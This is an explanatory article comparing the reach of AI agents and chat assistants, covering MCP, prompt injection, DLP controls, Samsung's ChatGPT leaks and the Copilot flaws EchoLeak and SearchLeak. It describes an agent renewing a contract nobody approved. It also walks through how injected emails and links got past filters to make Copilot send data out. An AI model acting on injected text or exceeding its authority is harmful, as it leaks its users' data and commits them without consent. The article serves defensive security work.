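# The blast radius of AI agents compared with chat assistants

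## What chat assistants and tool-connected agents can reach

The blast radius of an AI system is the harm that remains possible despite its security controls if the system makes a mistake, follows an attacker's text or has its credentials stolen. The term matters to companies because they use the same language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, in two different kinds of product. A chat assistant answers in a conversation, sometimes after a search, and takes no other action. In an agent, the model repeatedly chooses and calls tools until it has finished a task, and those tools may search a mailbox, change a customer's record or send a message.

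The data at risk with a chat assistant is mainly what people type or paste into it, while an agent can read whatever its login opens and can also alter, delete and send data. Companies already have data loss prevention (DLP) products for the first problem. These look for sensitive data on its way to a place it should not go, and warn, redact or block. How well they work for agents depends on where the data travels and on whose authority.

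### Reading, searching and acting

A plain chat assistant reads the developer's instructions, the user's messages, and any attached files, and it produces text. A lawyer who pastes in a contract has disclosed it to the company that runs the service, which may be serious, but the assistant has no login to the firm's files, so it cannot fetch another contract. If its answer is wrong, someone still has to act on it before anything happens.

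With search, a chat assistant reads web pages written by strangers alongside the user's question. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) groups chatbot search features with full browsing agents because both mix trusted instructions with untrusted web content. Search can also send a small amount of information out, since a query can include words from the conversation. A searching assistant still cannot change anything in another system.

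An agent can take several actions in response to one request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in her recent emails, summarize what happened, and save the result in a text file. The model chooses the steps, which can include searching her mailbox, retrieving messages and writing the file to disk.

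Agents are attractive because the model chooses the steps, but those choices can go wrong even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide published in August for corporate security chiefs, describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone more senior. Conventional software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing would help it process the invoices, and pay. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody decided that the company should sign the contract.

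### One request, step by step

Many organisations connect agents to their systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) says the revision of 28 July 2026 tightened the protocol's security and turned lessons from earlier failures into binding requirements. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the AI application the host. The host opens one client, a small connecting component, for each MCP server. The server is a program that offers another system's data and functions to the application.

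A customer relationship management system (CRM) is the database where a company keeps records of its customers, leads and sales. Salesforce sells a CRM and runs several MCP servers for it. Salesforce's *SObject All MCP Server* describes the most capable one. A salesperson who has connected that server to her assistant might, for example, ask for the contacts at a customer called Acme Corp.

The application first sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server returns a list that gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary English and a schema of the arguments it accepts. This server has eleven tools. Some read the database by looking up its structure, running queries, searching text or following links between records; others create, update and delete. The application combines this list with those from any other servers she has connected and gives them all to the model.

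The model then picks a tool. In MCP, tools are "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the request. Here the natural choice is `soql_query`, which takes a single argument, a query in Salesforce's own language. The model might write `SELECT Name, Title, Email FROM Contact WHERE Account.Name = 'Acme Corp' LIMIT 100`. A structured request like this, which a model uses to run a function in another system, is a tool call. The model writes the argument anew for each call. In the tool's description, Salesforce advises the model always to include a filter and a limit, but a query without them could return up to 50,000 records in one transaction.

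Next the application sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, with an access token, a digital key used in place of her password. She logged in once, when she set up the connection, and the application sends the token with every operation after that. The token lasts a year by default, though administrators can shorten this (Salesforce, 2026). The server runs the query with her permissions. According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, the agent can't access a field or record that is closed to her in the ordinary interface, and the audit trail attributes everything the agent does to her. The agent therefore can't exceed her rights, but the arrangement doesn't limit it to the rights her question requires.

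Finally, the server returns the matching records, and the application adds them to the conversation. The model reads them as part of its context, the text it works from, and either answers or makes another call. If a record contains a comment that an outsider typed into a web form, the model reads that too.

Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the specification, requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it only recommends human approval. Under its recommendations, a person *should* be able to refuse a call, and applications *should* show users a tool's inputs before sending them, to prevent exfiltration, the movement of data to someone not entitled to it. A product can therefore comply with MCP whether it asks the user before every change or never asks. In Salesforce's server, the description of the delete tool tells the model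 to confirm with the user. Deleted records stay recoverable for up to fifteen days, but MCP offers no tool for restoring them, so a person has to notice the loss and repair it by hand.

### How outside text can steer an agent

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow instructions that arrive in untrusted content. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him for interview. This is an *indirect* prompt injection because the candidate never touches the recruiter's system and only writes something that it will later read. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the typical case as a triangle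 of a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for her, and an outside source that the agent consults. It credits Greshake and colleagues with the early demonstration in 2023.

David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, and the comparison helps explain why prompt injection is hard to eliminate. SQL is a language for commanding databases, and for years attackers typed SQL commands into web forms and had the database execute them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database cannot mistake the data for a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the customer's record as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts the next token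 from everything before it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) also identifies the root cause as the lack of an enforced boundary between instructions and data in the context. Developers can mark the untrusted parts or train models to give them less weight, and both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection.

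Developers can't simply train a model to obey the user and ignore every instruction found elsewhere because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, agents need some of those instructions. A tool's documentation, for example, is outside text meant to change what the agent does. An agent asked to summarise one issue in a software tracker may read there that the issue depends on another, and sensibly fetch both. This differs from an attack in who wrote the text and how far it moves the task, and current systems have no reliable way to track who wrote it.

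When an agent has a login, injection becomes an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story Hardy called nearly true, about a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates users' code, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to record which authority it was using for which purpose.

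The salesperson's agent is in much the same position. It acts with her authority, and its instructions may come from anyone whose text ends up in the CRM. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, notes that manipulation therefore leads to wrong actions, where it used to produce wrong text.

Hardy's remedy was for the user to give the compiler a token that both identified a file and granted the right to write to it. The compiler would use that token to write the user's output and its own token to write the statistics. This works for a program that can keep the two tokens apart. But David C considers language models "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should plan for the worst case, as if the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call.

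This rule is pessimistic, since many injections fail. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tested 27 models with hostile text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, fifteen flagship models attempted the forbidden call in 19% of trials, and twelve cheaper models did so in 60%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. These were attempts in a sandbox, and the models predate the releases of autumn 2026, so the rates are weak evidence about today's best models. But a company that uses a cheap model for high-volume routine work should not assume that the flagship rate applies.

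The outcome of such an attempt depends on the software around the model. Mellafe Zuvic read the code of three widely available toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three restrict which tools the model can use, but none checks whether a particular call with its particular values is authorised. In a demonstration against a mock payment system, a compromised model proposed changing a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, and LangChain carried out the change through its normal process because the attacker's account number was well-formed.

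Security engineers would ordinarily apply least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the access its task needs. Salesforce recommends it and offers servers with narrower access, including one that can only read. The principle is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows the task in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software tracker. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write at all. The access she granted at the start covers both requests and everything else her account allows.

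### Putting numbers on the reach

OpenAI's guide defines three quantities for comparing deployments. The *reachable surface* covers the data and systems the agent can reach, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send to. The *effective blast radius* is the harm still possible with the controls in place. The *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential outcome the agent can cause before another independent decision.

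In an example with invented numbers, a salesperson wants help with renewal letters to three customers. She can paste their records into a chat assistant, or she can use an agent with her login. The agent can read all 40,000 customer records she has access to and send email from her account to any address. It has no other tools, and no one approves its steps. Her company later limits it to 50 records per task and bars it from emailing anyone outside the company.

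| | Chat assistant, three records pasted | Agent without limits | Agent with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | 3 records; can only reply to her | 40,000 records; can read and send; any email address | Any of the 40,000 records, at most 50 per task; can read and send; company addresses only |
| Effective blast radius | 3 records in the chat provider's hands, and bad advice | 40,000 records in outsiders' hands, and false messages in her name to anyone | 50 records per hijacked task in the wrong colleagues' hands, and false messages in her name inside the company |
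| Maximum completed effect | A wrong answer on her screen | One task that mails all 40,000 records to an outsider | One task that mails 50 records to the wrong colleague |

The cap reduces the most harm a single task can do by a factor of 800, and the ban keeps the remaining harm inside the company. Salesforce's own limit of 50,000 records per transaction would not have helped, because her entire database is smaller than that.

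The reachable surface shrinks much less than the other two. The cap limits how many records the agent reads in a task but not which ones, so it does little to protect a single customer whose file somebody wants to see. The limit of 50 records also applies to each task separately. If a record that the agent reads on a schedule contains hostile text, every run can release another 50 records, and 800 runs would cover the database. A salesperson who starts each run herself does decide whether the next one happens, but she isn't really deciding whether to release more records.

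If the agent's own software counts the records and checks the recipients, a thief who copies her access token can bypass both checks by querying the CRM directly. The blast radius is then 40,000 records again, with no restriction on where they go. If the CRM itself limits what the token can fetch, that limit also applies to the thief. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

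Limiting what an agent can send also doesn't undo what it has already read. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, with a person approving each outgoing message. That person can stop a bad message, but the agent has already read the sensitive record and might disclose it by another permitted route. In the invented sales example, up to 50 records per task still enter the model's context, nearly seventeen times as many as the salesperson would have pasted into the chat. If an outside company runs the model, it receives those records too.

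Current products can enforce some of this. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes settings that let administrators restrict the values an agent can use in its calls. Administrators can easily use such a setting to limit recipients. Actions that write to another system also need human approval by default. The record cap is harder to enforce because it requires a count across the whole task. A rule that checks each call separately will allow a request for 50 records and then allow the next one.

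### Four questions for an incident

OpenAI's quantities describe a deployment before anything has gone wrong. For comparing cases in which something did, from a pasted document to an agent with live credentials, four questions are enough:

1. What could the system reach? The answer includes data and actions that its login opened and its task never needed.
2. Whose text or mistake steered it? It may have been the user's slip, the model's own misjudgement, or a sentence that a stranger left where the agent would read it.
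3. Which control could have seen the harm? A DLP product on the salesperson's laptop can inspect what she pastes into a browser. If her agent runs on a provider's servers and queries the CRM from there, the records may never pass through the laptop.
4. What limited it? Sometimes a permission, a cap or a person's refusal did. In other cases a researcher happened to find the hole before a criminal, and the next company with the same setup cannot count on that.

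## Staff pasting company data into ChatGPT

Companies first had to deal with leaks through language models in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Employees caused these leaks without any attacker involved, by putting confidential material into the chat to get help with their work. The best-documented case comes from Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of memory chips and phones.

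### Samsung's leaks and its ban

Samsung's chip division had blocked ChatGPT for fear of leaks. It lifted the block on 11 March 2023 so that staff could get to know the technology, and sent a notice asking them to be careful with internal information. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported that three employees had entered confidential material within twenty days.

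One employee got an error in a program that downloads measurements of chip-making equipment from a database, so they pasted its whole source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in code that identifies defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, transcribed it with an app from the Korean internet company Naver, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes. Naver may therefore have received the contents of the meeting before OpenAI did, although the coverage was all about ChatGPT.

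Samsung responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes. That is roughly a thousand characters of code, or about 340 characters of Korean in the usual encoding, so a whole program or transcript wouldn't fit. An employee could still send a long file in pieces. Samsung also told staff that the data was now on an outside server and that the company had no way to get it back.

A stricter rule followed on 28 April. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, describes a memo that barred staff in the phone and appliance division from using ChatGPT and similar chatbots on any computer, tablet or phone at work. Outside work they could use such tools but could not type in anything about the company. Samsung could fire them for breaking the rules, according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. Oddly,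 the ban applied to a division with no reported leak, which by Jeong's account had not yet allowed ChatGPT, while the chip division kept some access. Other employers took similar steps. Gordon writes that Amazon had warned its staff in January, and Kim lists JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup among the banks that had banned or restricted these tools.

Samsung called its ban temporary but lifted it more than three years later, having steered staff towards its own model, Gauss, in the meantime. Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, reported that phone and appliance staff could use all three outside services from 12 June 2026. According to Digital Today, Samsung first ran a trial with 2,500 employees and now gives access only to people who complete security training. Nine days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and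 Codex to employees* (2026) announced an agreement covering every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, so the agreement gave staff an agent as well as a chat assistant.

### Where a company can step in

When an engineer pastes code into a browser chat and submits it, the browser encrypts the message and sends it over the network to the provider. The provider's servers decrypt it, run the model and send back an answer. The provider may also keep the conversation. Gordon noted that in 2023 OpenAI could train later models on what people had submitted. A company can place a control in the browser, on the device, on the network or in its contract with the provider.

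A browser extension can read text before the browser encrypts it. It can also detect whether an employee is using a personal or a company account, which look the same from most other monitoring points. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) relies on an extension for this. The extension misses anything an employee enters in a desktop app or in a browser where it isn't installed.

Software installed on the laptop also covers those other programs. It can monitor the clipboard and, in some products, track which file a piece of text came from, but it does not cover the employee's own phone.

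Companies often route traffic through a proxy, a server between their devices and the internet. Because chat traffic is encrypted, a proxy can read a prompt only if the company has installed its own certificate on the device, which lets the proxy decrypt the message, inspect it and encrypt it again. Without the certificate, the proxy can still identify and block the destination. Netskope, a security company that sells such proxies, found that 90% of the organisations it monitors block at least some AI apps. Traffic from a phone on a mobile network doesn't pass through the proxy.

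A company's contract with a chatbot provider can forbid training on the company's data, set a deletion date and give the company logs of what its staff do, but it can't stop anyone from pasting the wrong thing. It also covers only the company's own accounts. In April 2023 OpenAI said that business subscribers would be opted out of training automatically, while other users would have to opt out themselves. An employer couldn't see or change that setting on an engineer's personal account.

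None of these controls stops someone who photographs a screen and uploads the picture from a private phone. Samsung's ban on typing company information into AI tools outside work relied on staff obeying it.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

A DLP product that can read a prompt still has to detect whether the prompt contains sensitive data. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) says traditional products mostly use patterns, exact matching, fingerprints and predefined classifications. Many products now add trained classifiers. The methods fail in different ways, so companies usually combine them.

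A pattern rule looks for text of a certain shape, such as a payment card number, which usually has 16 digits, the last of which is a check digit. To test a candidate, the software doubles every second digit counting from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds up all the digits. The total is a multiple of ten for a valid number but not for nine out of ten random strings of digits, so staff aren't warned about most order numbers of the same length. The rule catches a card number inside a pasted complaint but misses the same number written out in words.

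Exact matching compares a prompt with the company's own records. The company gives the software a table of, say, customers' account numbers, and the software stores a hash of each one (a short code computed from the number). It then hashes the numbers in each prompt and looks for a match. This catches a real customer's account number and ignores a similar number that belongs to nobody. It misses a customer the employee describes without an identifier, such as "the hospital group in Leeds whose contract ends in March".

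Document fingerprinting extends this to passages of text. The software breaks a confidential document into short overlapping runs of words, hashes them, and keeps a selection of the hashes. If enough of these match hashes from a prompt, it reports a match, even when the employee has copied only one page. The software misses paraphrases. Suppose a confidential report says, "Yield on the new line fell to 61% after we changed the etching gas in March." An employee who types, "Since the spring gas switch, about four in ten of our chips fail," has disclosed nearly the same fact, but the two sentences share no run of three words.

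A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from examples what source code, contracts or medical notes look like. It can catch new code that no index contains yet, but it misses an algorithm that an engineer explains in ordinary English. It also has trouble telling a company's secret code from code copied from a public tutorial, so a strict setting interrupts a lot of harmless work.

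With sensitivity labels, a control doesn't have to recognise confidential content. A person or program labels a file as confidential, and the control checks for the label. This catches the upload of a labelled spreadsheet, whatever it contains, but usually misses three rows copied from it, because the label is attached to the file and the clipboard carries only the text. Labels can also fail inside an assistant that reads company files directly.

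Pattern matching would have done little to stop Samsung's leaks, since neither the programs nor the meeting transcript necessarily contained anything like a card number. Fingerprints of the company's code or a source-code classifier would probably have caught both programs. The transcript was harder to catch because it was new, so no index held it, and probably nobody had labelled it. Samsung's 1,024-byte limit was crude, but it would have blocked the transcript if pasted in one piece, without having to recognise it.

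### How much staff put into chat tools

Most of the figures come from companies that sell data loss prevention (DLP) or related products. These companies can observe what their customers' staff do, which isn't possible with a survey, but high figures help them sell their products, and their customers may not be typical.

Netskope analysed anonymised traffic from its customers between October 2024 and October 2025. Cyberhaven studied 222 companies in 2025, tracking data as it moved between programs. LayerX, a browser security company, published its figures in its *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026). Akamai has since bought LayerX and repeats many of the figures without giving a sample size. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, covers the subject in its annual report on data breaches. National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes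 Verizon's main results, which LayerX says are based on 858,440 events recorded by data loss prevention (DLP) products.

| | Sensitive data | Use of personal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Netskope | 223 policy violations a month in the average organisation | 47% of users, down from 78% a year earlier |
| Cyberhaven | 39.7% of interactions | 32.3% of ChatGPT use, 58.2% of Claude use |
| LayerX | 6.48% of conversations | 47% of conversations |
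| Verizon, quoted in National Law Review | Source code the most common type | 67% of users |

The two 47% figures match only by coincidence, because Netskope counts people and LayerX counts conversations. Someone who uses a personal account once a month counts fully in Netskope's figure and hardly at all in LayerX's. For ChatGPT alone, Akamai puts the personal-account share above 60%, nearly twice Cyberhaven's figure. Because the vendors' figures differ this much, the trend within one vendor's data is better evidence than any single figure. Netskope's trend is encouraging. The share of users on personal accounts fell while the share on company accounts rose from 25% to 62%.

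However, 14.4% of the conversations under a corporate email address in the LayerX data ran on a personal subscription rather than a company contract. Together with the conversations under personal addresses, these bring the share outside any company licence to about 55%.

The figures for sensitive data differ even more. Cyberhaven's share is six times that of LayerX, whose exact figure PPC Land reports. LayerX counts by conversation, which should raise its figure, because a conversation in its data averages about five prompts and one sensitive prompt makes the whole conversation sensitive. The unit of counting therefore can't explain the gap, and the definition of sensitive data is a more likely cause. Cyberhaven counts whatever its customers' own rules mark as sensitive, leaving out only customers who mark everything. It also counts copy-and-paste actions, and people paste documents more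 often than idle questions. Its 39.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often staff reveal something that would hurt their employer.

Netskope's count has the opposite weakness, because it includes only what a customer's rules detect. Half of the organisations have no enforceable data protection rules for AI apps. In the average organisation, violations doubled over the year while prompts rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month. Netskope concludes that many leaks go undetected. That is plausible, but Netskope has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and the figures would look the same if most of the new prompts were harmless.

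The sources agree more on what kind of data leaks. Source code accounts for 42% of the violations Netskope recorded, ahead of regulated data such as health and financial records at 32%. Security Point Break (2026) reports that source code also comes first in Verizon's data, followed by images and structured data. In Cyberhaven's data, code makes up only 8.3% of everything staff put into AI tools, which suggests employers guard code more closely than most of what staff paste. Engineers still send chat tools the kind of material that got Samsung's staff into trouble in 2023.

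Some accounts overstate the problem. LayerX presents Verizon's finding that 45% of employees regularly use AI at work, up from 15%, as a measure of unauthorised use. But as quoted in National Law Review, the finding covers AI use "authorized or not".

### How bad a chat leak can be

Samsung lost control of two programs and the contents of one meeting, but ChatGPT had no login it could use to fetch more. It is unclear whether any other user saw the material, according to Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*.

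ChatGPT is unlikely to give a competitor a program that one engineer pasted into it once, though many companies feared in 2023 that it would learn their secrets and repeat them. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model and doesn't store documents where other users can look them up. Models do reproduce some of their training text word for word, but mostly text that appears many times. Company data can leak more directly. Staff at the provider may read conversations, as Jeong reported of OpenAI in 2023. A thief may break into the provider, or into the employee's personal account, where the whole history may still be available long after the employee has changed jobs.

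A single paste can still do lasting damage. Netskope lists passwords and keys among the data that staff commonly send, often because they are inside code or a configuration file. Anyone who obtains a working key can log in to the system it opens, so the harm can extend beyond what the employee pasted. The company can cancel the key once it knows about the leak. If a competitor learns how its production line works, the company can't undo that, and it may also lose legal protection, since courts generally protect trade secrets only if the owner took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Leaks of customer data can harm the customers themselves, who had no say in whether it was shared.

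Experienced people make this mistake too. According to Akamai, news outlets reported in early 2026 that a US official had given a public AI tool internal material from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian government networks. The documents weren't classified, but the agency had not meant them for outside systems.

### What the defence takes for granted

The controls that companies built after 2023 rest on assumptions that seemed too obvious to state. In *Why Your DLP Policies Fall Short the Moment AI Agents Enter*, a practitioner's account, Neelakrishnan (2026) describes the scenario they assume, in which an employee sits at a computer and tries to move sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go.

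When an employee moves the data, the company can influence what that employee does. It can show a warning before the message is sent, so the employee can reconsider. Samsung's compulsory training and threat of dismissal both depend on this influence. DLP products can also learn how much data an employee normally handles and flag a sudden change. Software that routinely handles thousands of records an hour has no comparable baseline, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter it.

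The defence also relies on data leaving one message at a time. Samsung's 1,024-byte limit worked, to the extent that it did, because splitting a file is tedious for a person. But even in ordinary chat, Akamai points out, staff spread information over many prompts that may each look harmless, so a product that judges each message separately can miss what they reveal together. The longest 5% of conversations in the LayerX data have at least 18 prompts.

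Another assumption is that data leaves through a channel the company can monitor. This holds for a browser tab on a company laptop but not for a private phone. Automated programs often bypass the browser, and a browser extension can't monitor their traffic when they do. Netskope found that 70% of organisations connect to the address that software uses to reach OpenAI's models.

Finally, the defence rests on the assumption that disclosure is the only harm. If so, blocking the outgoing message is enough, and nobody needs to inspect what the model does next. That assumption was close enough to true for Samsung in 2023, because a bad fix from ChatGPT could do nothing until an engineer ran it.

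## Assistants that search company mail and files

Samsung's engineers could leak only what they pasted into ChatGPT, because it had no access to the company's files. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, searches company data itself. If an employee asks what a client agreed to last month, Copilot looks for the answer in her mail and in the files she has permission to open.

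In its basic form, Copilot only searches and answers questions. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. According to Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, Teams chats, personal OneDrive storage, Office files, and the company's internal sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but it also reads the emails they receive, which can come from anyone.

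### EchoLeak

Itay Ravia's team at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, reported a flaw in Copilot to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The team published the details on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. The flaw's number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

The attack started with an email from outside the company. Microsoft had a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. Ravia's team worded the email as a request to the recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier did not flag it. Ordinary office mail often contains instructions to its readers, so a filter that blocked all such emails would block a lot of legitimate work.

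Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind commonly split long documents into passages and convert each passage, along with the user's question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then retrieve the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Ravia's team didn't know exactly how Copilot's search worked, so they wrote one long email with sections on many everyday subjects, such as leave and staff induction. One of the sections was fairly likely to match whatever the employee asked about. The employee had to ask Copilot a question, but Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because she never had to open the email or click on anything.

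The retrieved email was in the model's context, along with the employee's question and the company's own documents. In it, the attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive information in that context and write it into a web address. Ravia calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which text from an untrusted source causes a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. Copilot is the confused deputy here, as the compiler was in Hardy's example.

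The team still needed to get that address, with the data inside it, to their own server. They first had Copilot show it to the employee as a link. Copilot removes links to outside sites from its answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, so a link written in a less common way got through. The employee would still have had to click it, so the team switched to an image, which a browser requests as soon as it appears on a page.

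Copilot's page also had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser could load images, most of them Microsoft's own services. Ravia's team searched these for one that would fetch content from any address it received. They found one in SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. Another, in Teams, worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, a Microsoft server passed the request on, and the company's data reached the researchers' server as part of the address. The email also instructed Copilot not to cite it as a source, so the employee would have had little reason to suspect it.

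The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that the attacker needed no password or account at the company. But the attack could take only what was in the model's context, which included the chat history, the messages and files Copilot had retrieved for the conversation, and details such as the names of the user and the company. So an employee who had asked about holiday rules exposed less than one who had asked about a merger.

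Few of the company's controls could have detected the leak. The employee had typed a harmless question, so a browser extension that checks prompts would have found nothing wrong. A proxy that decrypts traffic might have found the data in the image request, but only if the company inspected requests to Microsoft's services that closely. Microsoft's server, which was outside the company's network, sent the message to the attacker.

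EchoLeak has no known victims. Ravia's team knew of none, and Ravia said Microsoft had confirmed that the flaw affected no customers. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* also found no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft's statement is somewhat more credible because it ran the server that passed the requests on and could in principle check its records. EchoLeak is good evidence that such an attack was possible, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt one.

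Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no setting available to administrators could have prevented the attack. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a new DLP control that would have prevented it. Administrators can now stop Copilot from using email from external or untrusted domains, while staff can still receive and read that email. The drawback for staff who deal with customers is that Copilot can no longer summarise what a customer wrote.

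### SearchLeak

A year after EchoLeak, researchers at the data security company Varonis found another way to get data out of Copilot. *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that starts with a link instead of an email that Copilot retrieves. The link leads to Copilot's enterprise search page at a genuine Microsoft address, so filters that block suspicious sites were unlikely to stop it.

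The address of a search page often contains the search terms, so that people can save or share a search. Copilot treated the terms in the address as instructions. An attacker could write a request into a link, and as soon as an employee clicked it, Copilot would carry out the request with her permissions. Varonis had earlier found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot and was surprised that it also worked in the enterprise version.

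In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot searched for an email and put the email's title into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that marked Copilot's output as plain text, so that the browser would display the code for an image without loading the image. But the safeguard ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. Because Copilot's answers appear on the screen piece by piece, the browser had already requested the image by then.

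The content security policy still prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When asked to find pictures similar to one at a given address, Bing fetches that picture. The browser sent Bing an address on the attacker's server with the email title in it, and Bing requested that address.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
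|---|---|---|
| What the attacker sends | An email | A link to a genuine Microsoft page |
| What the employee has to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click once |
| What the attacker can get | Data already in Copilot's context | Data that Copilot can find with the employee's permissions |
| Microsoft service that passes it on | Teams | Bing |
| Severity score out of 10 | 9.3 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| Repaired | May 2025 | June 2026 |

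The scores for SearchLeak come from Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database respectively, as reported in The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026). The scoring system rates a flaw lower if it requires the user to do something, which probably explains part of the gap with EchoLeak. SearchLeak was worse in one respect, though, because its attacker could choose what to search for, while EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for the employee to ask about something valuable.

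Even an email title can be useful to an attacker, because many services send login codes by email and put the code in the title. Varonis points out that an attacker who can read such a code may be able to take over an account elsewhere. The attacker could then make many changes through that account, even though Copilot itself would have made none.

Microsoft repaired the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Varonis published a demonstration, and ThreatCluster reports that nobody had observed a real attack. The attack Varonis demonstrated needed all three weaknesses, so repairing any one of them would have stopped it. That repair might not have stopped a different attack from using Bing in the same way, and another team reported such an attack within about ten weeks.

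### Confidential emails in Copilot's answers

In early 2026 Copilot mishandled confidential emails with no attacker involved. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. On 21 January customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising such emails anyway. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault to an error in Microsoft's code that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft acknowledged the error in an advisory on 3 February.

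Microsoft said that Copilot Chat could return content from confidential emails that a user had written and that were in that user's own Drafts and Sent Items. According to its statement, which Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* prints in full, this "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". Some headlines suggested that confidential mail had leaked, but by Microsoft's account employees saw only summaries of their own emails, and no outsider saw them.

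The emails may also have contained other people's words, since a reply usually quotes the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that Copilot presumably had access to whole threads in those folders. The employee had received the quoted messages, so this doesn't contradict Microsoft's statement.

Microsoft also said that its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact". That is fair for the access controls, which determine who can open an email, but hard to accept for the DLP rule, which existed to keep these emails away from Copilot. Microsoft conceded in the same statement that Copilot is meant to exclude protected content and hadn't done so.

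A company has good reasons to keep a confidential email from an assistant even when the person asking wrote it. The employee may paste the assistant's summary into a document for a wider audience, where the email's label no longer protects it. Attacks like EchoLeak are another reason, because an attacker who gets text into the model's context may be able to extract anything else in it. While the fault lasted, a successful attack of this kind could have taken emails that the company believed it had excluded.

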